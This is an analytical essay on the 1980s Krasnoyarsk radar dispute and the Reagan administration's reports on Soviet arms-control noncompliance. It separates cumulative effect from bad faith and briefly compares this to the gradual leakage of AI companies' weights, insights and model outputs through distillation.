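# When small violations add up: the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute and the gradual leakage of AI knowledge

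## Small violations and the two reasons they might matter

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a list of arms control violations that his administration attributed to the Soviet Union. The list included a large radar in Siberia, which American intelligence had found the year before, coded signals from missile tests, and underground nuclear tests that may have exceeded the agreed size limit. Few of these would have changed the military balance, and several were hard to prove. American officials and their critics spent years arguing about what such a list meant. Companies that build artificial intelligence now have a similar problem. They lose know-how a little at a time, when an engineer changes jobs, someone copies a few files, or a competitor asks a model millions of questions.

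A small violation is a breach that, on its own, gives the violator little advantage or is hard to prove. If no single small violation deserves much of a response, it is not obvious why many of them together should.

People who worry about collections of small violations usually have one of two claims in mind, and they often confuse the two. The first is about cumulative effect, the total advantage a violator gains from many violations each too small to matter. The second is about bad faith, meaning that the violator joined or kept the agreement while intending to break it, or knowingly broke it and lied.

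Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose two villages share a lake and agree that each will take no more than 100 tonnes of fish a year. The eastern village has 40 boats and a dock scale that reads slightly low, so each boat lands 3 kilograms too much every day, which adds up to 30 tonnes across the fleet over 250 fishing days. The stock shrinks, though nobody in the village meant to cheat or knows about the excess. The western village has an accurate scale, but its headman sends one boat out at night with the lamps off, takes five fish, and tells the neighbors that the boat never left the dock. Losing five fish doesn't harm the stock, but the neighbors now know that the headman lies, and they would be foolish to rest the next agreement on his word.

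The eastern village needs a new scale, but that would do nothing about the western village's lie. The two problems also require different evidence. Establishing a cumulative effect means measuring the gains and showing that they add up. The size of the gain matters little when establishing bad faith, which requires evidence that the violator knew about the violation and hid it.

Both claims appeared in the American debate over the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations that produced the main nuclear agreements of the 1970s. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical study of those agreements, concluded that Soviet camouflage and questionable compliance since 1972 cast doubt on good faith in the talks. In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists asked what the Reagan charges would mean strategically if they were all true, and answered "Not much."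 The United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviet Union had little ability to attack. Perhaps only a nationwide missile defense could have shaken confidence in them, and the charges included just one vulnerable radar of disputed purpose. This argument about strategic effect is compatible with the study's argument about intent.

*Technology and politics*, a chapter on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), makes a similar distinction. It discusses a model in which one side moves a fixed number of intercontinental ballistic missiles among a larger number of silos while the other side checks a sample. One extra missile would be politically significant because it would raise doubts about intentions. Its military significance would depend on how many missiles the two sides already had.

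SIPRI then sorts violations by intent and military significance. A deliberate and significant violation is an attempt at "break-out", a rapid move past the treaty's limits, and calls for a major diplomatic or military response. Most violations are accidental and harmless. A deliberate but harmless violation might be a probe of the other side's intelligence services, and the right response depends on the situation. SIPRI considers accidental but significant violations highly unlikely. This must be right for a single act, since a state wouldn't build a missile field by accident. But SIPRI grades violations one at a time, so its scheme doesn't account for cases like the eastern village, where purely accidental violations added up to a significant total.

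### What the ABM Treaty banned

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to find and track incoming nuclear warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. Both superpowers were building such systems by the late 1960s. Each deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. If one side defended its whole territory, the other would have to add missiles to keep that ability. A partial defense might be more dangerous in a crisis. It could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the weakened retaliation that followed a successful first strike, and so reward whoever fired first.

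Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, in Moscow on May 26, 1972. In Article I, each country promised not to deploy a defense of its national territory "and not to provide a base for such a defense". Each could keep two small defense sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

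The scope of the treaty's ban depends heavily on the word "base". A country could in principle build interceptors quickly and store them out of sight, but large radars take years to build, and satellites can observe the work. The negotiators therefore put tight limits on radars, so that a country seeking a nationwide defense would have to begin with years of visible construction, giving its rival time to respond. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty to Nixon, read the ban as covering even radars deployed for other purposes, if they were capable of ABM work and could support a nationwide system.

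A treaty of this kind forbids early steps toward a danger as well as the danger itself. An illegal radar might give its owner no military advantage for years but still shorten the other side's warning time. The significance of a single breach is unusually hard to judge because much of its value depends on what the violator might build next.

### Three jobs for a large radar

An early-warning radar detects missiles at long range and roughly estimates how many are coming and where they are headed. A space-tracking radar follows satellites and other objects in orbit. A battle-management radar has to track warheads accurately enough to steer interceptors toward them, even while nuclear weapons explode nearby. Only battle-management radars are "ABM radars" under the treaty, which let each country place new ones only at its permitted ABM sites and test ranges.

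Both countries wanted early-warning radars, and a country that can see an attack coming has less reason to panic. But a radar that can track warheads might also help to shoot them down. Article VI(b) therefore allows each country to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The State Department explained that the rule minimized the chance that such radars would help to defend points in the interior. A radar on the coast that faces the sea cannot follow a warhead down to the cities behind it. It is also a poor basis for a defense because it stands where an enemy can most easily destroy it.

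Space-tracking radars got no such rule, which left a gap because a phased-array radar can do all three jobs to some degree. It steers its beam electronically, without turning a dish, and can follow many objects at once. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two delegations tried to control large phased-array radars by agreeing not to deploy any with a "potential" above three million. They defined potential as mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters, so a radar that emits 30,000 watts on average through a 100-square-meter antenna is exactly at the limit. They exempted permitted ABM and early-warning radars, as well as radars that track objects in outer space or help to verify treaties.

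Above the size limit, whether a radar is legal depends on its purpose, which an outside observer has to infer from where the radar stands, which way it faces and how it was built. American negotiators had worried since before the treaty existed that early-warning radars could also serve missile defense. In July 1970 they stated that the Soviet Union's Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential", and that they would object to any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles protecting them. The Siberian radar of 1983, near the city of Krasnoyarsk, stood far inland, and the argument over it began with what it was for.

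### Settling unclear cases in private

The negotiators expected disputes, so Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which either government could raise doubts about the other's compliance. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and a group of advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, defended this rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), when the commission was in its sixteenth session. He said privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid and direct, but admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

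According to SIPRI, the members assumed the agreement should survive and treated an apparent violation as a problem to clear up by discussion and compromise rather than by issuing a verdict.

Article VI(a) of the ABM Treaty forbade either country from giving its air defenses the ability to counter strategic missiles, or from testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. Without this rule, a country with thousands of anti-aircraft missiles might have gradually improved them into a missile defense. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system operating during ABM tests at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan. This may have been a forbidden test, or the radar may have been there for range safety or to take measurements, uses that the American delegation had exempted in its unilateral statement of April 1972. The United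 States raised the matter in the commission, and the activity stopped shortly afterward.

The two sides then spent several years defining what counted as testing a radar in ABM mode. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978), a radar had been tested in ABM mode, in essence, if it had guided an interceptor or had tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Normal operation did not count as such a test just because a missile happened to cross the radar's field of view. Both governments also promised not to test air-defense and ABM equipment at the same time on the same range, to avoid repeating the confusion of 1973.

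None of this established what the Soviet Union had been doing. A prompt stop is about equally consistent with an innocent practice that was not worth a quarrel and a deliberate probe that ended once somebody noticed.

The wider record of the 1970s is similarly ambiguous. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, describes most of the early problems as falling into gray areas of the treaty, which the two countries dealt with by agreed statements. The official American summary that accompanies the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reports that in each case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity ceased or additional information eased the concern. The Senate Intelligence Committee was warier when it considered the prospects for a second SALT treaty. It credited vigorous American pressure in the commission with halting an expansion of Soviet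 concealment, but expected nearly all of the existing concealment to continue. This record is good evidence that the commission could contain small problems when the United States pressed them, but much weaker evidence of Soviet good faith, since a cautious cheat would also back off under pressure.

### How much is enough to matter

Governments cannot treat every doubtful radar test as a crisis, so they need a significance threshold, the size of gain above which they consider a violation to matter by itself. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, proposed a well-known way to set one, based on whether the United States could detect a violation in time to deny the violator its benefit.

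The threshold depends on what both sides already have. SIPRI dismisses as absurd an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 multiple-warhead ICBMs in ordinary-looking sheds. With arsenals as large as they were in the 1980s, a violation had to be very big to bring a real advantage, and a very big violation would be very hard to hide. This argument is persuasive about hidden missiles, but less so about a violator who takes small steps in the open, each with an innocent explanation, and so does not rely on concealment. SIPRI also concedes that a military threshold requires agreement on military doctrine, and that Americans did not agree on doctrine even among themselves.

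Violations that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it. If the threshold is *T* and each violation brings a gain of *g*, the total passes the threshold once the number of violations exceeds *T*/*g*. With a threshold of 100 and gains of 5, this happens at the twenty-first violation. But gains often don't add up this way. A thief who already has a stolen blueprint gains nothing from a second copy, and an oversized nuclear test brings a country no closer to a missile defense. Gains can also reinforce each other. The interceptors of the 1970s and the battle-management radars that guided them could protect people only when used together. Anyone who alleges a cumulative effect therefore has to say what the violations add up to and check that their gains combine to produce it.

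Inferring bad faith is also difficult because observers interpret a breach according to what they already think of the violator. The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1818 allows the United States and Canada to keep one small ship each on every Great Lake, armed with a single 18-pound cannon. SIPRI recounts that both sides violated it repeatedly, often in ways that were militarily significant by the standards of the day. The agreement still survived for more than 165 years and relations between the two countries became cordial, whereas far smaller breaches did far more damage to relations between Washington and Moscow.

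### What can leak from an AI company

The knowledge in an AI model can leave a company as weights, algorithmic insights or outputs. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the full set and has suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. An algorithmic insight is something a person can remember that makes training or using AI cheaper or better, such as a way of preparing data or the knowledge that an obvious approach fails. The outputs are the model's answers to its users. A prompt and its answer make up an exchange.

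A model's outputs can leak its capabilities through distillation, which means training another, usually weaker, model on them. The new model learns to imitate the outputs and so acquires some of the original model's abilities, even if the new model's developer never sees the original's weights.

Stealing the complete weights of a leading model would by itself exceed almost any threshold for a significant violation. Insights and outputs mostly leak in smaller amounts. An engineer who joins a competitor takes along years of experience, only some of which belongs to the old employer. A single exchange with a model is smaller still, and it looks much the same whether it comes from an ordinary customer or from one of the distillation campaigns against American models.

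## 1983–1986: the radar is found and the charges are added up

In July 1983, American analysts noticed a half-built radar in satellite pictures of central Siberia, near the village of Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. The frame of the transmitter building was complete, and workers had fixed transmitting modules to about three-quarters of its sloping face. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret study from that January, lists what the analysts could establish from pictures alone. They could measure the radar's location, orientation, size and antenna tilt, but they had to infer its purpose.

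The radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and its antennas faced northeast across eastern Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery and face outward. If this was an early-warning radar, it violated both requirements.

The site had two main buildings 840 meters apart, one to transmit and one to receive. The analysts compared them with other radars of the same new design. The receiver looked likely to reach 86 meters, the height of those at Pechora, Lyaki and Sary Shagan, and the transmitter matched the one at Sary Shagan. The transmitter had reached roughly the stage that Pechora's had reached two and a half years after construction began there, so Soviet builders had probably been at work for two years or more before anyone in Washington noticed.

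The late discovery was awkward for the treaty, which relied on satellites to spot large radars early. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, from March 1985, blamed cloud and the long northern nights. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the delay at about 18 months and said American intelligence had not known to look there. The discovery still left plenty of warning, because Americans expected the radar to start operating in 1987 or 1988, and a nationwide defense would also have needed interceptors and other radars.

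The slope of the antennas was one of the best clues to the radar's purpose. They leaned back 20 degrees, like those of the Soviet early-warning radars the analysts had measured. At that angle, the older Hen House radars could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. Satellites can pass anywhere overhead, so the Hen House radars meant mainly for tracking them used several antennas, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky. The battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees. The analysts concluded that the Siberian radar was for early warning. The slope is good evidence that it wasn't built mainly to track satellites, but a difference of 5 degrees is weak evidence against battle management.

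### What was it for?

A space-tracking radar would have been legal wherever it stood. An early-warning radar in that position would have broken the treaty but might have done little harm. A battle-management radar would have been illegal and could have been the first piece of a nationwide defense.

General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner in the Standing Consultative Commission, asked the Soviet side to stop construction while the two governments discussed the radar. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar would track manned spacecraft during flight and landing and help verify agreements on the use of outer space, which would have been legal uses. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, described the exchange from a leaked copy of a classified American report.

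Ellis replied that the radar stood in the wrong place and faced the wrong way to see Soviet manned spacecraft launch, enter orbit or land. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviet side had identified as early-warning radars. The Federation of American Scientists, usually a critic of the administration, doubted that ordinary satellite tracking could justify the expense. The federation estimated that the radar would see fewer than 10 percent of the satellites in orbit, and that the radars around Moscow already covered those. By December 1986 a Soviet official, Katayev (1986), had admitted in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b).

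The Federation proposed a fourth explanation, that the radar would guide weapons against satellites. The existing Soviet anti-satellite weapon could take three hours to reach its target, leaving the target time to maneuver. A faster version might strike within about 30 minutes, over Soviet territory, and the new radar was in the right place to guide it. The treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space for any purpose, and the United States had used its own phased-array radars in an anti-satellite network until 1975. This theory made Moscow's account more believable. But it depended on a weapon the Soviet Union might develop later, and it offered no particular reason for copying the design of an early-warning radar.

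Early warning explained the radar's location better. The new radar filled what the classified report called the last gap in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles. The CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar*, a 14-page study from May 1986, was subtitled "Closing the Final Gap in Coverage". *The Soviets and SDI*, from November 1986, described the radar as part of a network of nine new ones that would mostly duplicate or supplement older coverage.

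The radar's site did not fit this explanation well. The Federation called the installation a "late warning radar". It stood more than 5,000 kilometers from the Bering Sea, so missiles launched at eastern Siberia from submarines there would stay below its horizon for their whole flight. According to the leaked report, a legal site on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes of warning. The Los Angeles Times' 1987 editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* added that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally. Some analysts thought the builders had wanted a railroad and ground without permafrost, but the Federation thought the Soviet Union could have overcome both difficulties.

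The remaining explanation was battle management, and the inland site counted as evidence for it because several Soviet ICBM fields lay within a few hundred kilometers. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that large phased-array radars were "the foundation for any system of territorial defense", which was why the treaty restricted them. Hamm took a similar view in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (Heritage Foundation, 1983) and wanted the United States to leave the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. The radar also became a leading example for Republican hardliners, many of them in the Senate, who already doubted that the Soviet Union would keep any agreement.

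The radar's position near missile fields is weaker evidence of a missile defense than it seems, because, as the Federation pointed out, few places in the Soviet Union were far from a strategic target. The radar also faced only the North Pacific, while missiles from the United States would come over the Arctic and those from submarines might come from the Indian Ocean. A serious defense would have needed more radars to guide its interceptors, and the Federation saw no sign that any were being built.

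American intelligence officers were divided too. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA specialist on strategic weapons, told senators in June 1985 that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that steered interceptors, but that this did not show an intention to build a nationwide defense. Senator William Proxmire followed up in writing, and Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, replied. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported the reply in *The New York Times*. Gates wrote that such radars "appear less suitable" for battle management to some analysts than to others. They are large and cannot move, so an enemy can attack them directly, and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere can blind them. A defense that depends on a few such sites may not be worth having. Gates still worried that the Soviet Union could deploy one.

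These disagreements made little difference to the legal verdict, since an early-warning radar and a battle-management radar were both illegal at Abalakovo. Gordon found that many experts who criticized Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the radar broke the treaty. They disagreed with Perle about how dangerous it was.

### Seven charges, then nineteen

The radar soon became one item on a much longer list of charges. Congress had asked for an account of Soviet compliance, and an interagency committee spent months preparing it. On January 14, 1984, Reagan approved the verdicts in secret directive number 121. The directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1984), opened by describing an "expanding pattern" of noncompliance.

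The public version, a message and fact sheet, went to Congress nine days later (Reagan Library, 1984). It covered seven issues: the radar, toxin and chemical weapons in Asia, a large military exercise held with too little notice, coded signals from missile tests, a possible second new ICBM, the possible deployment of the banned SS-16 missile, and nuclear tests that may have exceeded 150 kilotons.

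The administration expressed different degrees of certainty in its findings. It called some plain violations, the radar "almost certainly" a violation, the new missile and the SS-16 probable violations, and the nuclear tests a "likely" violation. The fact sheet did not give probabilities for these terms or indicate whether "probable" was stronger than "likely".

It also separated legal obligations from political commitments. The ABM Treaty was in force, so breaking it was illegal. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, was a political commitment. The second SALT treaty, SALT II, changed category. Both countries signed it in 1979, and international law forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. After the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify, the only commitment left was each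 side's promise to respect the limits as long as the other did. Coding test signals was therefore a legal violation in 1980 but a broken political commitment by 1983.

How each charge fared over the next two years is easier to see in a table.

| Charge | Kind of obligation | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and toxin weapons | Legal | Violation | Violation | Violation |
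| Too little notice of the Zapad-81 exercise | Political | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Legal | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new type of ICBM | Political | Probable violation | Violation | Violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Legal | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation |
| Radioactive leaks from underground tests | Legal | Not covered | Violation | Violation |
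| Air-defense equipment in ABM tests | Legal | Not covered | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Movable ABM components | Legal | Not covered | Ambiguous, potential violation | Ambiguous, potential violation |
| Rapid reloading of ABM launchers | Legal | Not covered | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

The fact sheet named two ways violations could harm the United States. Known violations might bring the Soviet Union a military gain, and they also gave Americans reason to suspect others that nobody had detected. The second argument treats evidence of bad faith as evidence about cumulative effect, because a government that knowingly breaks rules is more likely to have hidden gains as well. This argument needs proof that the known violations were deliberate, because otherwise a misread clause would cast suspicion on everything else the Soviet Union did.

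Outsiders struggled to test any of this. *Soviet violations broader than told* (Acres, 1984) reported that the published evidence was substantially weaker than what the administration held. That may have been true, since intelligence agencies protect their sources, but the public had to take the strongest part of the case on trust.

In October 1984 Congress received a much harsher assessment from the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers on arms control. The committee had reviewed 25 years of Soviet conduct and sent its report to Reagan in December 1983, but he held it for ten months. Representative James Courter proposed an amendment to force its release. On the House floor, Norman Dicks asked whether the amendment was meant to undercut existing agreements, and Courter denied it, according to the debate preserved in the Reagan Library's *Arms Control and Disarmament, General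 Advisory Committee on*.

The committee found "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements it examined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. In treaty law, a material breach is one serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the treaty. The Arms Control Association, a research and lobbying group in Washington, dismissed most of the claims as stale. One of them, about Soviet aircraft carriers in the Turkish straits, was made under a 1936 convention that the United States had never signed. Reagan did not endorse the findings. In the covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), he told Congress that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the committee's method or conclusions.

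Declassified pages of the Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report* claim that Soviet noncompliance had become markedly more frequent since 1972. This is less damning than it sounds because the Soviet Union also had many more rules to break. The two SALT agreements, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Helsinki Final Act all dated from 1972 or later. American satellites had also improved, which made violations easier to detect.

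The same pages show that two groups of officials could agree on what had happened and still count different numbers of violations, because the count depended on legal interpretation. In January 1984 Reagan had told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The committee believed that Soviet forces had used such weapons in Afghanistan, but it found no breach of the Protocol's explicit terms, because the Soviet Union had reserved the right not to be bound toward countries outside the Protocol, and Afghanistan was one of them. The committee did bring other charges over the same conduct, including illegal transfers of toxins under the Biological Weapons Convention.

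By February 1985 the administration had reached judgments on nineteen issues. A participant quoted in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the interagency review a "knockdown, drag-out, blood-on-the-floor free-for-all." The administration set out its judgments in Directive 161, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), and sent Congress a public version. It cleared the Soviet Union on two of the nineteen issues, the reuse of old missile sites and the conversion of a missile submarine to carry cruise missiles, although it thought the converted submarine was about as threatening as the original.

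The administration had called the radar "almost certainly" a violation and now called it a violation. The directive gave greater confidence about the radar's purpose as the reason, because construction had continued and Moscow had still offered no credible alternative explanation. The continued construction is weak evidence, since the Soviet Union would also have kept building a permitted radar. The administration's added confidence came mostly from the lack of a credible explanation, which is better evidence, though Ellis had already rejected the space-tracking account before the first report.

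The administration drew different conclusions from evidence it called ambiguous. It found a "likely violation" on nuclear tests but only a "potential" one on movable ABM components. It said its evidence on the testing of air-defense equipment alongside ABM equipment was insufficient for a full assessment, yet judged in the same finding that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty.

That last verdict is less contradictory than it looks, because the administration had no single conclusive incident but had seen many similar ones over a long period, and Moscow had not changed its practice after American complaints. Dozens of cases of an air-defense radar running during an ABM test are harder to dismiss as coincidence than one, but they could still share an innocent cause, such as a crowded test range where air-defense crews routinely switch on their equipment. The two governments signed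 a new understanding on such incidents in June 1985, and the White House conceded that it might prevent future concerns if both sides observed it.

### How Directive 202 added up the charges

On December 20, 1985, Reagan signed a third directive, Directive 202, which was the December edition of the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985). He again found a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance", and this time he gave three arguments, in two short paragraphs, for why small violations should matter.

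"In a fundamental sense, all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important," Reagan wrote, because each one breaks a promise and raises doubts about Soviet commitment to arms control. This claim of bad faith, like the headman's five fish, does not depend on the size of the violation, but it does require the violation to be deliberate. Most of the findings state whether the Soviet Union broke a rule and leave open whether it knew it was breaking one. The White House blamed the radioactive leaks from underground tests on a failure to take precautions, which is carelessness. Coding a missile's signals is certainly deliberate, but SALT II banned coding only where it impeded verification, so the Soviet military might have believed it was within the rules.

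Reagan then wrote that violations are unequal in another sense, and that some have little apparent military significance. He thought even these could become precedents for more threatening violations if the United States left them unaddressed. This argument is about future behavior, so it can be right even if a violator gains nothing from the first breach. It also implies that the remedy is to object early.

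The record gave some support to the idea that small breaches grow. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-25 in 1983 and deployed it in 1985 despite American objections. But not all small breaches grew. Soviet notice of military exercises improved in 1983, then fell back to the bare minimum in 1984 and 1985, which was grudging but no worse than the original breach.

Third, Reagan argued that issues that matter little individually "could conceivably become significant when taken in the aggregate." He hedged this claim more heavily than the other two, and wrote "issues" where he had been writing "violations", so the sum could include conduct that nobody had shown to be illegal.

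The administration added up the charges in one area, missile defense. Directive 161 considered four Soviet activities: the rapid reloading of ABM launchers, movable ABM components, improved air-defense missiles, and the joint testing of air-defense and ABM equipment. Its findings ranged from insufficient evidence to a probable violation. It followed each finding with almost the same sentence, that this and other Soviet activities suggested the country "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory." A final entry considered the four activities together with the radar and drew the same conclusion. In Directive 202, the administration included the sentence in its discussion of the radar as well.

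This repetition makes the case look stronger than it was. A reader could count five or more findings that point to a nationwide defense, but each finding refers to the others for support. The administration had drawn one inference from five activities and repeated it under each.

The inference was reasonable. Unlike most of the charges, these activities could reinforce each other, so several modest steps might produce a capability that none of them provides alone. A large radar could follow warheads at long range and pass the data to smaller movable radars, which the Soviet Union could set up quickly. Improved air-defense missiles could add to the number of interceptors, and a launcher that reloads quickly can fire more than once. Gertz (1986), in *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, reported from a secret version of the December findings that Soviet crews could reload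 a launcher in little more than two hours and had tested a new air-defense missile, the SA-X-12, against a short-range ballistic missile at least once.

Most of the individual charges were weak. Only the radar was a firm violation, and the CIA's analysts disagreed about whether it suited a missile defense. Joint testing was a probable violation, and the rest were ambiguous or unproven. Several of the charges also shared a plausible innocent explanation. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep and modernize one ABM system around Moscow, and better launchers and more tests would have served that purpose too. The evidence justified close attention to Soviet missile defense, but not a claim much stronger than "may be preparing."

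The charges outside missile defense didn't combine in the same way. Giving too little notice of a military exercise, for example, didn't help a radar track warheads. These charges could support a claim about Soviet character, but the alleged violations didn't contribute to a common military capability.

Some charges also overlapped, because several concerned a single missile, the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviet Union had already named the SS-24 as its choice. It described the SS-25 as a modernized SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The White House argued that the SS-25 was a violation either way. If it was new, it was a second new type. If it was an improved SS-13, its warhead was too light for its throw-weight, the total payload the missile could carry, and so broke a rule intended to stop either side from quickly adding warheads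 to single-warhead missiles. The administration also objected to the coded signals from SS-25 tests, the concealment of the missile's launchers, and its deployment. These were separate legal questions, but counting them as separate signs of bad faith would exaggerate the evidence.

Politicians added up the charges anyway. Before the Geneva summit of November 1985, Symms, a Republican senator from Idaho, told Reagan that the Soviet Union was committing two new violations of SALT II, two of the SALT I Interim Agreement and two of the ABM Treaty. Reagan's officials came to treat the reports as cumulative evidence. In March 1987, Reagan told Congress that the series of reports "taken as a whole" gave a clear picture of a continuing pattern (Reagan Library, 1987). But several of the reports had reaffirmed the same findings, and repeating a finding doesn't make it more likely to be true.

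### The critics' case

Spurgeon Keeny, then head of the Arms Control Association and a former deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the December findings unbalanced. He said in The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985) that they ignored how far the Soviet Union was plainly keeping its agreements. This is a fair objection to the word "pattern", because a list of suspected violations leaves out how often the country could have cheated but complied.

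Michael Krepon, a verification specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of the administration's charge that the Soviet Union had exceeded a limit of 2,504 strategic missile launchers and bombers. The public version did not mention that Moscow had been dismantling older SS-11 launchers and Bison bombers to stay within the limit. Officials replied that the secret version included this, and that the Soviet Union was still slightly over because the United States did not accept that some Bisons had become refueling tankers. The secret estimate reported by Gertz was between 2,522 and 2,544, though the newspaper mistakenly described these as warheads. By that estimate, the excess was 18 to 40, or at most 1.6 percent, and part of it depended on whether the disputed Bisons still counted as bombers.

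Krepon thought this was typical. He said Soviet officials usually exploited ambiguities in treaties, and opponents of arms control immediately called the results violations. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that Moscow had planned its SS-13 argument while it was still negotiating SALT II. If so, the Soviet Union acted in bad faith in the everyday sense, because it signed a rule when it already had a way around it in mind, but it may not have broken any rule.

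The Federation also objected to the baseline because two of the three nuclear treaties in its review had never come into force, as the United States had not ratified them. One of these, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, provided for data exchanges that would have helped settle the argument over test yields. The Federation feared that a badly handled complaint might destroy the agreements, which it considered far more valuable than anything the Soviet Union could gain from the alleged violations.

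Statements by some of Reagan's own officials helped the critics. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said early in 1985 that American security "has not yet suffered" from Soviet noncompliance. Nine months later, Directive 202 stated that the Soviet Union had made military gains in strategic offensive arms and in chemical and biological weapons. Both statements could be true, because a country can make gains too small to reduce its rival's security. In that case, the total gain in early 1985 would have been below the significance threshold. An unnamed American official called the December findings a political document. Bunn and Rubin (1987) continued the argument in *Analysis of the Administration’s Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, published in *Arms Control Today*.

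Defenders of the administration could answer that 1985 was too early to measure the harm. McClure, in *The History of Arms Control Treaty Violations*, reminded the Senate that the United States had kept to the naval treaties of the 1930s after Japan had publicly abandoned them. A government that waits until violations have changed the military balance may respond too late. The comparison is persuasive for the radar, which would take years to finish and might have supported a later defense, but much less so for an exercise that was already over.

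### Thule, Fylingdales and a proposed trade

The Soviet Union made accusations of its own about two large PAVE PAWS early-warning radars that the United States was building in Georgia and Texas. They stood near the edges of the country, but each covered 240 degrees, including a good deal of American territory. The Federation thought the Soviet complaint had some merit under the outward-facing rule.

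The more important dispute concerned Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England. The United States had operated early-warning radars at both places since before the ABM Treaty, and in the 1980s it set out to replace them with phased-array models. Washington said it was modernizing existing radars, but Moscow considered them new radars on foreign soil, which the treaty did not allow.

According to *Reagan’s brolly; Gorbachev’s Galoshes*, an article from January 1986, Soviet negotiators had offered to halt the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States left Thule and Fylingdales as they were. Washington refused, but the offer remained Soviet policy. In November 1987, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues advised the Soviet leadership, in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, to seek a deal in which both countries mothballed the three radars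 and dropped their complaints. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They dismissed the other American charges about missile defense as biased.

Even if the countercharge was right and Thule and Fylingdales were illegal, that did not make the Siberian radar lawful, and the two Western sites at least faced the direction from which an attack would come. The offer is more useful as evidence about military purpose, because a government secretly counting on the radar to anchor a nationwide defense would have had good reason to keep it. But Moscow may have made the offer expecting Washington to refuse, in which case it risked nothing.

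### The end of SALT II restraint

The administration was also divided over how to respond to the violations. In early 1985 the Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations" to cancel any Soviet gain, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to settle the old charges before any new agreement, and the State Department preferred to write clearer treaties. Perle doubted that the Standing Consultative Commission could help, because he thought that it existed to clear up technical ambiguities and that the United States was now dealing with violations.

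The United States could respond most easily through SALT II. Since 1982 Reagan had promised not to undercut the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He extended the policy in June 1985 but warned that the United States could not accept "a double standard that amounts to unilateral treaty compliance." He also asked the Pentagon to propose proportionate responses to any violations that Moscow failed to correct.

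On May 27, 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would base future decisions about its nuclear forces on the Soviet threat rather than on the SALT limits. That November the Air Force put another B-52 bomber armed with cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over one of the SALT II limits.

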